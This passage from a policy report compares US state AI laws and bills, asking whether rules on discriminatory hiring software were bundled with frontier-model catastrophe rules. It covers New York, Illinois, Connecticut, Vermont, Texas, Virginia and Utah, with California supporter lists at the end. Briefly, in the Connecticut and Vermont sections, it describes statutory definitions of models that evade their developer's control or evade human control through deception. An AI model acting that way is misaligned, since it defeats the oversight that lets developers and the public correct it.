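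According to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*, the bill died in the Assembly on January 7, 2026, and returned to the Senate. Gonzalez held a hearing on it that month and amended it again in late May. The Senate passed it a second time on June 3 and delivered it to the Assembly. FastDemocracy lists no later action. Legislators adjourned that week. If they don't return to pass the bill before the two-year session ends on December 31, Gonzalez will have to introduce a new one.

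The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 8 in 2025 and by 48 to 13 in 2026, and Robert Ortt, the Republican leader, voted for it both times. The Assembly held no vote, and its leaders have not publicly explained why. The Business Council of New York State's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026), a memo from an employers' group, gives one likely reason. The council shared the aim of ending unlawful discrimination but strongly opposed the bill, objecting to its vague definitions, its burdensome audits and the frivolous lawsuits it might encourage. Businesses in Colorado and California had made similar complaints.

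The camps behind the two bills were not rivals. BillTrack50's *NY S01169* lists 19 Senate sponsors of the New York AI Act, all Democrats, including Gounardes. He also attended Gonzalez's hearing. Neither senator appears to have made support for one bill conditional on the other.

### A shortcut for frontier developers

The last version of the New York AI Act would have linked it to the RAISE Act. The bill required developers of high-risk systems to run a programme for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination, but it treated developers who complied with section 1422 of the General Business Law as having met that requirement. This almost certainly refers to the RAISE Act, because the RAISE bill added sections 1420 to 1425 to that law, according to the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*.

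This shortcut is odd because a frontier framework deals with risks such as nerve agents and loss of control. A company could follow one fully and never check whether its model marks down women's job applications. The drafters may have wanted to spare large developers from running two risk programmes. Those developers would still have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and undergo yearly audits, but the auditor would have had less to examine.

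The sentence left the two rules separate. The RAISE Act stays as it is if the New York AI Act fails. If the legislature repealed the RAISE Act, the bias bill would lose one exemption but keep all its duties.

### Other New York bills on AI and work

Gonzalez introduced a second broad bias bill, the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act (S 1962), in January 2025. Legilist's *S 1962* shows it still in her own committee a year later.

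She had more success with rules for the government itself. In June 2025, both chambers passed S 7599, which requires state agencies to write impact assessments for automated decisions, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7599*. In February 2026, Hochul signed another of her bills, on public bodies' use of AI. Like Connecticut's 2023 law on its own agencies, these measures cost private employers nothing.

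In June 2026 both chambers also passed S 8706, an employment bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to report each year how AI affects their hiring and how many jobs it has eliminated. It is not really a bias rule, because a company that replaced 200 clerks with software would not have to report whether most of them were over fifty. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide on it.

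MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. Legislators passed bills on companion chatbots, personalised prices and training data. The New York AI Act also regulated uses of AI, but it covered jobs, schools, housing, health care, finance and legal services, while the bills that passed each dealt with a narrower problem.

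### Illinois put AI into its Human Rights Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed House Bill 3773 in August 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It is a short amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination law. When employers recruit, hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people, they may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. They also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race, and they must notify workers when they use AI for these decisions.

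The words "has the effect" cover unintended discrimination, as *Griggs* did. If the supermarket's software ranks mothers lower for gaps in their work history, the chain could be liable even if nobody meant to exclude them. A rejected mother could file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights, as with any other workplace discrimination.

House Bill 3773 is much narrower than the Colorado and New York bills. It covers only employment, so it does not help someone whose bank or landlord uses biased software. Its duties apply to employers, not to the companies that write the software. It requires no impact assessment, audit or explanation of individual decisions. Much of the conduct it bans was probably already illegal. Its main additions were the duty to notify workers and a clear statement that using software does not excuse discrimination.

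Two broader bills have not become law. House Bill 5116 of 2024, the Automated Decision Tools Act, would have required companies to write a yearly impact assessment of the software they use for consequential decisions. It died when that legislature's term ended in January 2025. Senate Bill 2203 of 2025, the Preventing Algorithmic Discrimination Act, revived the idea. The legislature that did not pass House Bill 5116 did pass House Bill 3773. Neither of those two bills imposed duties on frontier models, so the most obvious difference between them is how much each required of business.

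### From a loan bill to a frontier law

Illinois's frontier law, Senate Bill 315, began as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois leaders often file placeholder bills like this to have something to amend late in a session. The bill sat idle for a year. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment with the frontier text on May 11, 2026, and both chambers passed the bill within sixteen days.

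| Date (2026) | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate Executive Committee, on the first AI amendment | 13 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate | 52 | 5 |
| May 26 | House Executive Committee | 12 | 0 |
| May 27 | House | 110 | 0 |

These votes come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which also lists the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers among the sponsors. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

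Most of the act follows California and New York, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident from New York. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a frontier framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The audit is the main new feature. California and New York had both removed compulsory audits from their bills, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to require them of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure:

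1. Each year, a large developer hires an outside auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
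4. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing, before every release, whether the model can help users with bioweapons. An auditor who finds that engineers skipped the test must report it. But the act lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a developer that set a very lax one for passing the test could still get a clean report. New York's bias bill had a similar weakness in principle, since its auditors would have checked whether a company had taken reasonable care, but they would also have had to judge the accuracy and reliability of software that companies used for decisions.

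Senate Bill 315 adds no duties on discrimination but leaves existing ones in place. Its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws, so a company that follows its frontier framework does not count as complying with the Human Rights Act. This is the opposite of the shortcut in New York's bill. The act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes this as a bar on local regulation of AI, but the act's text mentions only frontier models, so Chicago could probably still pass its own rules on hiring software.

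### What separation can and cannot explain

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier law | RAISE Act, signed 2025 and amended 2026 | Senate Bill 315, signed 2026 |
| Outside audits of frontier developers | Dropped from earlier drafts | Every year from 2028 |
| Statewide AI bias law for private employers | None | House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026 |
| Broad impact-assessment bill | Passed the Senate twice | Failed |

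Keeping the frontier bills separate from bias rules probably made them easier to support. Anthropic could endorse Senate Bill 315 without taking a position on the hiring tools its customers build, and banks and hospitals had little reason to oppose it. If Edly-Allen had added a chapter like the New York AI Act, employers' groups would have had a reason to oppose the whole bill.

But the developers' support may explain the votes just as well as the separation of catastrophe rules from bias rules, and the two effects are hard to distinguish. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes an Anthropic executive who was proud that the company was the first AI lab to back the bill. In New York, IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act once Hochul had agreed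 to align it with California's law. By then the largest developers already had to prepare for most of these duties in California, so another law on the same model added little to their costs. The audits in Illinois did add to those costs, but Anthropic still supported that bill.

The large majorities also leave room for doubt. Senate Bill 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and needed only 60 votes, so it could have lost 50 and still passed. A bill this popular could perhaps have carried a bias chapter as a rider, in Gilbert's terms. But nobody tried, and the vote on a bill with little organised opposition is weak evidence of how members would have voted on one that employers were fighting.

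New York's bias bill failed to get a vote in the Assembly two years in a row, even though it was a separate bill with a committee chair as its sponsor and a large Senate majority. The RAISE Act may have used up the attention legislators had for AI in 2025, but that doesn't explain the bill's failure in 2026. That year, the Assembly finished with the chapter amendment in March, nearly three months before the bias bill arrived, and then found time for several other AI bills.

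New York's leaders could legally have put the bias and frontier rules into one bill, which would have forced the Assembly to vote on the bias rules to pass the frontier ones. Hochul insisted on rewriting the frontier duties because she found them too broad and unspecific, and a bias chapter with compulsory audits and a presumption against companies would have given her more to object to. She might have vetoed the combined act, or demanded a chapter amendment that removed most of the bias rules and signed the rest.

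In Illinois, a trade between the bias law and the frontier bill is unlikely because Pritzker signed the bias law in 2024, almost two years before Edly-Allen filed her frontier text. The bias law could also pass without a frontier bill, since it was a small change to a statute that employers already knew, and an agency was already in place to enforce it.

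## Separate chapters in one act: Connecticut, 2026

Connecticut Governor Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, after two years of threatening to veto James Maroney's AI bills. The law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15), has 39 sections and runs to 74 pages. Section 2 is a catastrophe rule that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Sections 7 to 14 are a bias rule about software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Most of the remaining sections deal with children, chatbots and training in AI skills.

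### The frontier section

Section 2 uses much the same definitions as California's Senate Bill 53, including the thresholds for computing power, revenue and scale of harm. Unlike California's act, Connecticut's doesn't count a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk in itself.

Frontier developers may not punish employees for whistleblowing that state law already protects. They also may not retaliate when employees who manage serious risks report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. By January 2027, large developers must let these employees report such dangers anonymously and give them reasonable updates. The developers must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone a report accuses.

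Suppose an engineer learns that her managers cancelled a test of whether a new model could help build a bioweapon. She can report this anonymously, and the directors should hear about it within about three months. But the act doesn't require the company to run the test or to tell the state about her report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut also omitted the published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports that other frontier laws require.

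The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's. An injunction would probably worry a large developer more, because the company would have to obey it while appealing.

### Notices about employment software

From October 2027, the supermarket chain must notify applicants in writing before it uses a ranking tool to help decide whom to hire. The notice must give the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. The software company must either supply the information the chain needs for the notices or agree by contract to send them itself.

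Under Section 13, using such a tool is also no defence to a discrimination complaint. If the tool marks down mothers for gaps in their work history, the chain can't escape liability by blaming the software. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the chain tested for bias, but the act doesn't require testing. Banks and health insurers told legislators that Attorney General William Tong had already issued a memo applying existing discrimination law to AI, so this section may have changed little.

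A rejected mother would know that the chain used a ranking tool, but not why it ranked her low. Colorado's replacement act, signed the same month, gives people an explanation and human review, and covers more than employment. Connecticut's act requires impact assessments only from state agencies, which must publish one at least sixty days before they start using an AI system they have bought.

### Separate definitions, dates and enforcement

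| | Frontier developers | Employment software |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | 2 | 7 to 14 |
| Regulated parties | Companies that train models above the computing threshold | Employers that use the software, and its developers |
| Start of duties | October 2026; anonymous reporting by January 2027 | October 2027; the no-defence clause starts in October 2026 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 and an injunction | The attorney general enforces the notices as a matter of unfair trade practices |
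| Chance to fix a violation | None specified | Sixty days, if the attorney general allows it, for violations before 2028 |

The act is an omnibus with no common duty. Its frontier and employment parts each define "person", in almost the same words. The sections on AI subscriptions and companion chatbots share a definition of artificial intelligence from section 17, but neither the frontier section nor the employment definitions use it. The legislature could repeal either the frontier rule or the employment rule without changing the text of the other.

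A pilot programme in section 33, which is voluntary for developers, comes closest to covering both kinds of harm together. From July 2027, the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five private organisations to check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms and "other harms". Each organisation proposes which risks it will check, so one could offer to test both whether a model discriminates and whether it helps users with pathogens.

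### What the Senate amendment cut

Both rules were in the bill long before the final negotiations. The statement of purpose for the General Law Committee's original draft, included in the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history, mentions processes for frontier developers and a ban on discriminatory uses of employment software. The committee, which Maroney co-chaired, finished that draft on February 25 and approved a revised version on March 16.

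On April 21 Maroney replaced the entire text on the Senate floor. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) of the committee's version shows that both rules had been stronger.

| | Committee version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades its developer's control | Could be a catastrophic risk in itself | Must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime |
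| An employee reports a catastrophic danger | The company must investigate and eliminate any danger it confirms | The company must give updates and inform its directors |
| Updates to the employee | Monthly | "Reasonable" |
| An employer rejects an applicant | The applicant learns the main reasons and can correct data from other sources | No such rights |
| Software has a discriminatory effect | Explicitly banned | Using the software is no defence |
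| An employer fails to give notice | The applicant can complain to the human rights commission | Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules |

The frontier section lost its only requirement that a developer remove a danger. A large developer can now meet its reporting duties by receiving the engineer's warning, keeping her informed and passing the warning to its directors, even if it then releases the model unchanged. The employment sections also lost the explanation and correction rights that would have helped a rejected applicant most.

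These matching cuts are weak evidence of a trade between the two rules, because the amendment changed most of the bill. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended version, the amendment also removed limits on how the state could use AI during union contracts and a programme that would have given some companies legal protection. It added the pilot programme, the rules for state agencies and a long section on social media.

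### Who wanted each part

The *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee summarises testimony from a March 4 hearing. Employers complained mostly about the employment sections. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) argued that state law already protected workers, hospitals called the rules unworkable, and a restaurant association worried about small businesses. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted impact assessments before employers used the software, human review of every AI decision, and a right for workers to sue.

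The frontier section attracted less attention. The committee said it wanted to let employees report dangerous activities without fear of retaliation, and Representative Nick Menapace called these protections essential to public safety. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected to the definitions of frontier developers and foundation models. A consortium of colleges asked the committee to make sure the rules didn't cover academic researchers. Connecticut Voices for Children praised the whistleblower protections but thought the bar for "catastrophic risk" was extremely high, and suggested adding lower tiers modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The committee's summary lists no frontier developer among the witnesses.

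Unions also had a stricter bias bill to support that session, Senate Bill 435 from the Labor and Public Employees Committee. It would have required bias audits and let applicants opt out of automated decisions, according to the National Law Review (2026). Danté Bartolomeo, the state's labour commissioner, testified that her department would have had to approve the auditors. In *Testimony of Diego Flores Romero and Karley Nadolski* (2026), two students from a Yale law clinic that represents the AFL-CIO supported the bill and asked for stronger enforcement.

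Senate Bill 435 reached the Senate calendar on April 20, the day before the vote on Senate Bill 5. It was still there on May 4, two days before the session was due to end, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026). The news site CT Mirror reported that Maroney had added a Labor Committee provision on automated employment decisions to Senate Bill 5. He left out the audits. Senate Bill 5 already had its own employment rules before the Labor Committee received Senate Bill 435 on March 5, so it combined bias and frontier rules before the merger.

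### Why Lamont signed

The Senate passed the amended bill by 32 votes to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it by 131 to 17 on May 1. The House had refused to vote on Maroney's bill a year earlier because of Lamont's veto threat.

This time the bill included things Governor Lamont wanted. He had requested the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026) and backed a bill for a regulatory sandbox. Maroney's amendment added parts of both. From 2028, social media companies must verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before showing minors a personalised feed, and their default settings must limit that feed to an hour a day. The sandbox is only a plan so far, with recommendations due by January 2028.

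The act also contains several other rules for technology companies and employers:

- Operators of companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. With minors, they must also prevent romantic or manipulative conversations.
- Large providers of generative AI must embed data in images, audio and video that helps people recognise them as AI-generated.
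- Employers that give official notice of mass layoffs must disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI.

CT Mirror's report on the House vote described a deal between Lamont and Maroney. The amendment added the governor's proposals to the bill containing Maroney's AI rules, so the two would pass or fail together, and the House then agreed to take up the bill. If Lamont had vetoed it, he would have lost that way to enact his own social media rules.

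The bill also required less of employers than Maroney's earlier ones. It covered only employment decisions and did not require private companies to conduct impact assessments. Several House Republicans said the changes had addressed many of their worries about small businesses. CBIA still complained of costly obligations, particularly for hiring, in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026), published the day after the Senate vote.

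It is hard to tell whether the cuts or the additions mattered more to Lamont. Maroney had also cut his 2025 bill heavily without persuading the governor, which suggests the additions were important. But by 2026 public concern about chatbots had grown after reports of suicides by young users, and Tong had backed many of Maroney's ideas from the start of the session, so Lamont may have been readier to sign an AI bill regardless of these changes.

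The frontier section doesn't seem to have influenced Lamont's decision to sign. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) discusses social media, chatbots, employment notices and job training, but doesn't mention frontier developers. WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reports that Lamont talked about parents' rights and the workforce at the signing. He evidently had no strong objection to whistleblower protections, but nothing he said suggests they helped persuade him.

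### Logroll, rider or neither?

The deal between Lamont and Maroney resembles a logroll. Lamont got his social media rules and a plan for a sandbox, and Maroney got Lamont's signature. But the bias and frontier rules were both on Maroney's side of the deal, so neither was traded for the other.

One of them could still have been a rider that passed because the rest of the bill was popular. The large majorities don't rule this out, since the rider in Gilbert's example passes unanimously. The employment rules are more likely to have been the rider, because employers still objected to them after the amendment, and few legislators wanted to vote against protecting children.

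The Senate passed Maroney's broader bias bills in 2024 and 2025 without Lamont's social media rules attached, so it would almost certainly have passed a few notice requirements as a separate bill. The House is harder to judge because it never voted on those bills, but a majority for the weaker rules seems likely, given the Republicans who welcomed the 2026 changes.

The frontier section would probably have passed on its own too. It cost most businesses nothing, and the objections at the hearing were mainly to its definitions. CT Mirror's accounts of the two floor debates mention no legislator objecting to it. On the day Lamont signed the act, the Illinois House passed a much stricter frontier bill with no votes against it.

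The two rules therefore look more like parts that were each acceptable on their own than like a logroll or a rider. Maroney told CT Mirror that he was combining bills because the session was running out of time. That explains why he added other bills in April, but the bias and frontier rules had been together since February. Connecticut's habit of packaging measures better explains why those two were combined. In a state with a single-subject rule, opponents could easily have challenged a section on hiring software in a bill "concerning online safety".

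Even so, if Lamont had vetoed the act over the employment notices, the whistleblower protections would have failed too, though hardly anyone had opposed them.

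## Borderline cases: Vermont, Texas, Virginia and Utah

The bill texts show bias and catastrophe rules bundled together in Vermont and, in a weaker sense, in a Virginia draft that lasted four weeks. The Texas and Utah bills can look similar, but Texas passed a mild bias rule with no frontier duties, and Utah's bill joined frontier rules to child safety.

| Bill | What it regulated | Outcome | Form of bundling |
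|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont H.341 (2025) | High-risk systems, models with dangerous capabilities, all generative AI | Died in committee | Common duty |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | AI systems built or used with certain intentions | Law | None |
| Virginia HB 747 (2024), first draft | High-risk systems and generative AI | Rewritten in committee, then postponed | Common duty, but for general safety |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | High-risk systems | Vetoed | None |
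| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Frontier developers | Died in the House | Frontier rules with child safety |

### Vermont's "inherently dangerous" systems

Representative Monique Priestley, a Democrat, introduced H.711 in January 2024 and H.341 in February 2025. Both were about "inherently dangerous" AI systems. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025) puts three kinds of system in this category:

- high-risk systems, which include software that is a controlling factor in a consequential decision, but also AI in vehicles, medical devices and critical infrastructure;
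- "dual-use foundational models", which have at least 10 billion parameters and are good at dangerous tasks, or could easily become so, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception;
- generative AI systems of any size.

The bill's definition of dual-use models closely follows the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. That definition makes the bill much easier to classify as a catastrophe rule than Connecticut's 2024 draft, which named no weapons.

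Developers and deployers of any system in the category had to take reasonable care to avoid nine kinds of foreseeable harm, including crime, physical injury, and discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability. The same sentence would have covered both a ranking tool that marks down mothers and a model that helps someone make nerve gas. This is a common duty for bias and catastrophe, and a clearer one than Connecticut's.

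The duty was also fairly strict. Developers could not sell an inherently dangerous system until they had tested it at least as stringently as the federal AI Risk Management Framework recommends. Consumers could sue over violations that harmed them, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the rules.

But the category was so broad that the bill's paperwork suited neither harm well. Before using its ranking tool, the supermarket chain would have had to send the state a "safety and impact assessment" with the same thirteen items as one for a frontier model. One item covers the risks of unintended or unauthorised uses, which suits a chatbot that a terrorist might misuse, but a hiring tool can discriminate even when used as intended. Another concerns how the system affects consequential decisions, and the chain could have answered that managers interview the top twenty applicants. No item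 directly addresses discrimination, even though the duty of care covers it.

The exemption for small businesses has the opposite fault. It makes sense for a corner shop that buys hiring software, but it also applies to developers, so a small start-up could have released a model that helps people make pathogens without having any duties under the bill.

The dual-use definition would have made little practical difference, because nearly every model that met it would also have been a generative AI system, with the same duties. The bill would have imposed no more duties on a model that could help build a bioweapon than on an app that writes birthday cards. A single category can cover both harms, but Vermont's ignored most of the differences between them.

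Neither of the Vermont bills, H.711 and H.341, got a vote. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.711* (2024) page lists no committee meetings on the bill. FastDemocracy's *H 341* (2025) shows H.341 before the House commerce committee in April 2025, and BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) gives May 29, 2026 as the date it died.

H.711's failure is hard to attribute to the common duty, since most bills die in committee. Priestley introduced a separate bill on "certain" AI systems, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.710* (2024), on the same day, and it got no further than H.711. The idea of inherent danger reappears in the statement of intent of a later liability bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026).

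### Texas and the intent standard

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature), in December 2024. Fortune (2025) described it as largely concerned with discrimination, unlike California's SB 1047, and the text as first filed supports that description. Its main duties applied to high-risk systems, much as in Colorado, and none depended on a model's computing power or dangerous capabilities. It also banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring.

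On March 14, 2025, Capriglione replaced it with a much shorter bill, House Bill 149. According to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, technology lobbyists became more determined to stop AI rules after President Trump took office, and Capriglione's fellow Republicans noticed.

| | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Companies must take reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully |
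| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Notice that AI is in use | From companies with high-risk systems | From government agencies and health care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | For some adverse decisions | None |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |

The final text of HB 149, which the Texas Legislature passed under the same title, adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. If the supermarket's tool ranks mothers lower but nobody at the chain intended this, the chain has not violated the act. The attorney general could use the rankings as evidence of intent, but would also need something else, such as an email in which a manager asks for software that screens out mothers. A rejected applicant could still rely on federal employment law, which has covered unintended discrimination since *Griggs*.

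The intent standard therefore means that the bias rule adds little to existing law. The discrimination it bans was already illegal, and it does not require anyone to look for discrimination. It does let the attorney general sue, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix, and it applies to the software's developer as well as the employer.

HB 149 keeps part of HB 1709's impact assessment as a list of information the attorney general may demand after receiving a complaint. The list includes the system's purpose, data, outputs, performance measures and known limitations, but not the analysis of discrimination risks that HB 1709 had required. The omission is odd because the Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 cites testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias.

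HB 149 has no catastrophe rule either. Its nearest provision bans AI systems intended to incite people to harm others or commit crimes. A developer whose chatbot helped a terrorist would not break this rule unless it had intended the chatbot to incite harm or crime. The act also protects defendants from liability when someone else uses their system in a prohibited way. Frontier laws mainly address accidents and misuse by other people, so an intent standard would remove most of their content. Bias rules also lose a great deal under such a standard, but they still cover deliberate discrimination, which does occur.

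The Texas House passed HB 149 146 to 3 in April 2025, and the Senate passed it 31 to 0 in May. The House then accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, and it took effect in January 2026. A bias rule this mild would probably add few opponents to a frontier bill, but it would also do little for the people it is supposed to protect.

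### Two Virginia bills

Virginia's House Bill 747 of 2024, by Democratic Delegate Michelle Maldonado, contained the same clause on corrigibility as Connecticut's first draft. Its duties on general-purpose models applied to "generative AI", which it defined to include foundation models. The impact assessment for these systems had to evaluate harm to health and safety as well as to "fundamental rights". Harm to those rights probably includes discrimination, so the same assessment covered both bias and safety. Like Connecticut's, the assessment had no threshold of scale, so it was a general safety rule rather than a catastrophe rule.

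The duty lasted less than a month. On February 5, 2024, a House committee took up a substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), which dropped the whole section on generative AI. The substitute kept the definitions of foundation models and generative AI, though no duties depended on them anymore. It contains no explanation for dropping the section.

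Dropping the section did not get the bias rules passed that year. The committee postponed the new version the same day, by a voice vote, to 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). A legislative subcommittee discussed the bill again in September, including its penalties, and Maldonado wanted to adjust the definitions, according to the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Meeting Summary* (2024). The chair, Senator Adam Ebbin, asked staff to draft a merger with another bill, which dealt with the government's own use of AI, not frontier models.

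Maldonado returned in January 2025 with House Bill 2094, a bias bill. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) mentions general-purpose models in its section on developers' duties only in a rule on marking AI-generated content. That rule is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The bill also covered fewer decisions than Colorado's act. As introduced, it applied only where software was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning no human had reviewed the result or given it meaningful consideration. If the supermarket's managers had studied the applications themselves, the chain could have argued that its ranking tool was exempt.

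VPAP's *HB2094* (2025), a bill history from the Virginia Public Access Project, records three close votes:

| Date (2025) | Chamber | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 4 | House | 51 | 47 |
| February 19 | Senate, with changes | 21 | 19 |
| February 20 | House, on the Senate's version | 52 | 46 |

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, and the House sustained the veto on April 2. In *Governor's Veto* (2025), he objected to the burden on start-ups and small firms, predicted lost jobs and investment, and pointed out that existing laws already deal with discrimination. The document does not mention catastrophic risk.

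Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that civil interest groups that often support such bills also resisted this one. The privacy group EPIC took the position "oppose unless amended" in its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*. Maldonado's bill was too weak for some supporters of AI regulation and too burdensome for the governor. The bill had no frontier rules, so they caused neither problem.

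### Utah's two safety plans

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced Utah's House Bill 286 in January 2026. It was a frontier AI bill that also covered child protection. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required some developers to publish and implement "public safety and child protection plans" and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have barred them from making materially false statements about the risks it covered, and given whistleblowers legal protection. A substitute that Fiefia proposed on January 28 kept both kinds of plan.

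According to an AI-generated summary from the Better Utah Institute, the bill would have required large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold as in California, to have a plan for catastrophic harms. Those that also ran a chatbot minors were likely to use would have needed a separate plan to protect children. Because a company could not have satisfied both requirements with the same plan, the bill resembled an omnibus act more than a common duty. But it did not bundle bias and catastrophe rules, because it dealt with frontier developers and children, not decisions about jobs or loans.

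Supporters of Fiefia's bill often presented it as a children's bill. Fiefia said that AI was "already shaping kids' lives", according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). The Utah PTA's page on the bill, *HB0286S01* (2026), explains it entirely in terms of how AI products affect young users. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* mentions help from AI experts and child safety groups, and reports 90 percent support among Utah voters. That figure doesn't show how many of those voters cared about bioweapons or would have backed a frontier bill without the part on children.

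The bill's popular half was not enough to get it passed, and it died on March 6 without reaching the Senate (BillTrack50, 2026). KSL had reported at the start of the session that some of the state's leading AI policy experts thought Fiefia's proposals might stifle progress and bring Utah into conflict with the Trump administration. Neither concern was specific to one half of the bill.

Pairing frontier rules with child safety still makes sense, because several of the largest frontier developers also run chatbots that teenagers use. Both of Utah's plans would therefore have applied to the same few companies, whereas a bias chapter would have affected many more. Parents' groups can also explain a child-protection plan to legislators more easily than a threshold of 10^26 operations.

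The frontier laws that states have enacted do not usually include child-safety rules. California, New York and Illinois passed theirs without a child-safety chapter. Connecticut's 2026 act combines frontier and child-safety rules, but it also contains a bias rule.

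## Who supported which bills

In California, bias bills and frontier bills had mostly different supporters, but their most persistent business opponents were the same. This is easiest to check in California because its legislative committees publicly list the organisations that register a position on a bill and quote from some of their letters.

### The camps in California

Civil-rights, consumer, privacy and labour groups backed the bias bills. In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 57 registered supporters of AB 1018, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions, including Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, Consumer Reports and the state's firefighters' union. The bill's sponsors (in California, the outside groups that champion a bill) were the service workers' union SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how technology affects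 workers and tenants. They wrote about harm that had already happened, such as lending software that was twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances.

AB 1018 had 66 opponents. Some were technology trade associations, but most came from industries that use automated decisions or might have to document them: hospitals, insurers, credit unions, dentists, staffing agencies, the College Board and ten local chambers of commerce.

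The frontier bills at first drew support from a much narrower range of groups. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had 39 supporters in June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and MIT AI Alignment, or small technology companies. SEIU California was the only union. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had arranged the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

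By September 2025 support had widened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 54 organisations in favour of SB 53, including Anthropic, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California and at least ten children's, parents' and youth groups. Some of these groups will evidently support a frontier bill even if it lacks the kind of child-protection plan that Fiefia proposed in Utah.

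### How much the lists overlap

The figures below measure the overlap between two lists as the percentage of organisations on either list that appear on both. The lists come from the committee analyses of June 18, 2024 for SB 1047, July 2, 2024 for AB 2930, September 11, 2025 for SB 53 and July 15, 2025 for AB 1018. Variants of a name count as one organisation, so Encode, a youth group that works on AI, is counted once although it appears three times on the SB 53 list.

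| | Frontier bill | Bias bill | On both | On either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
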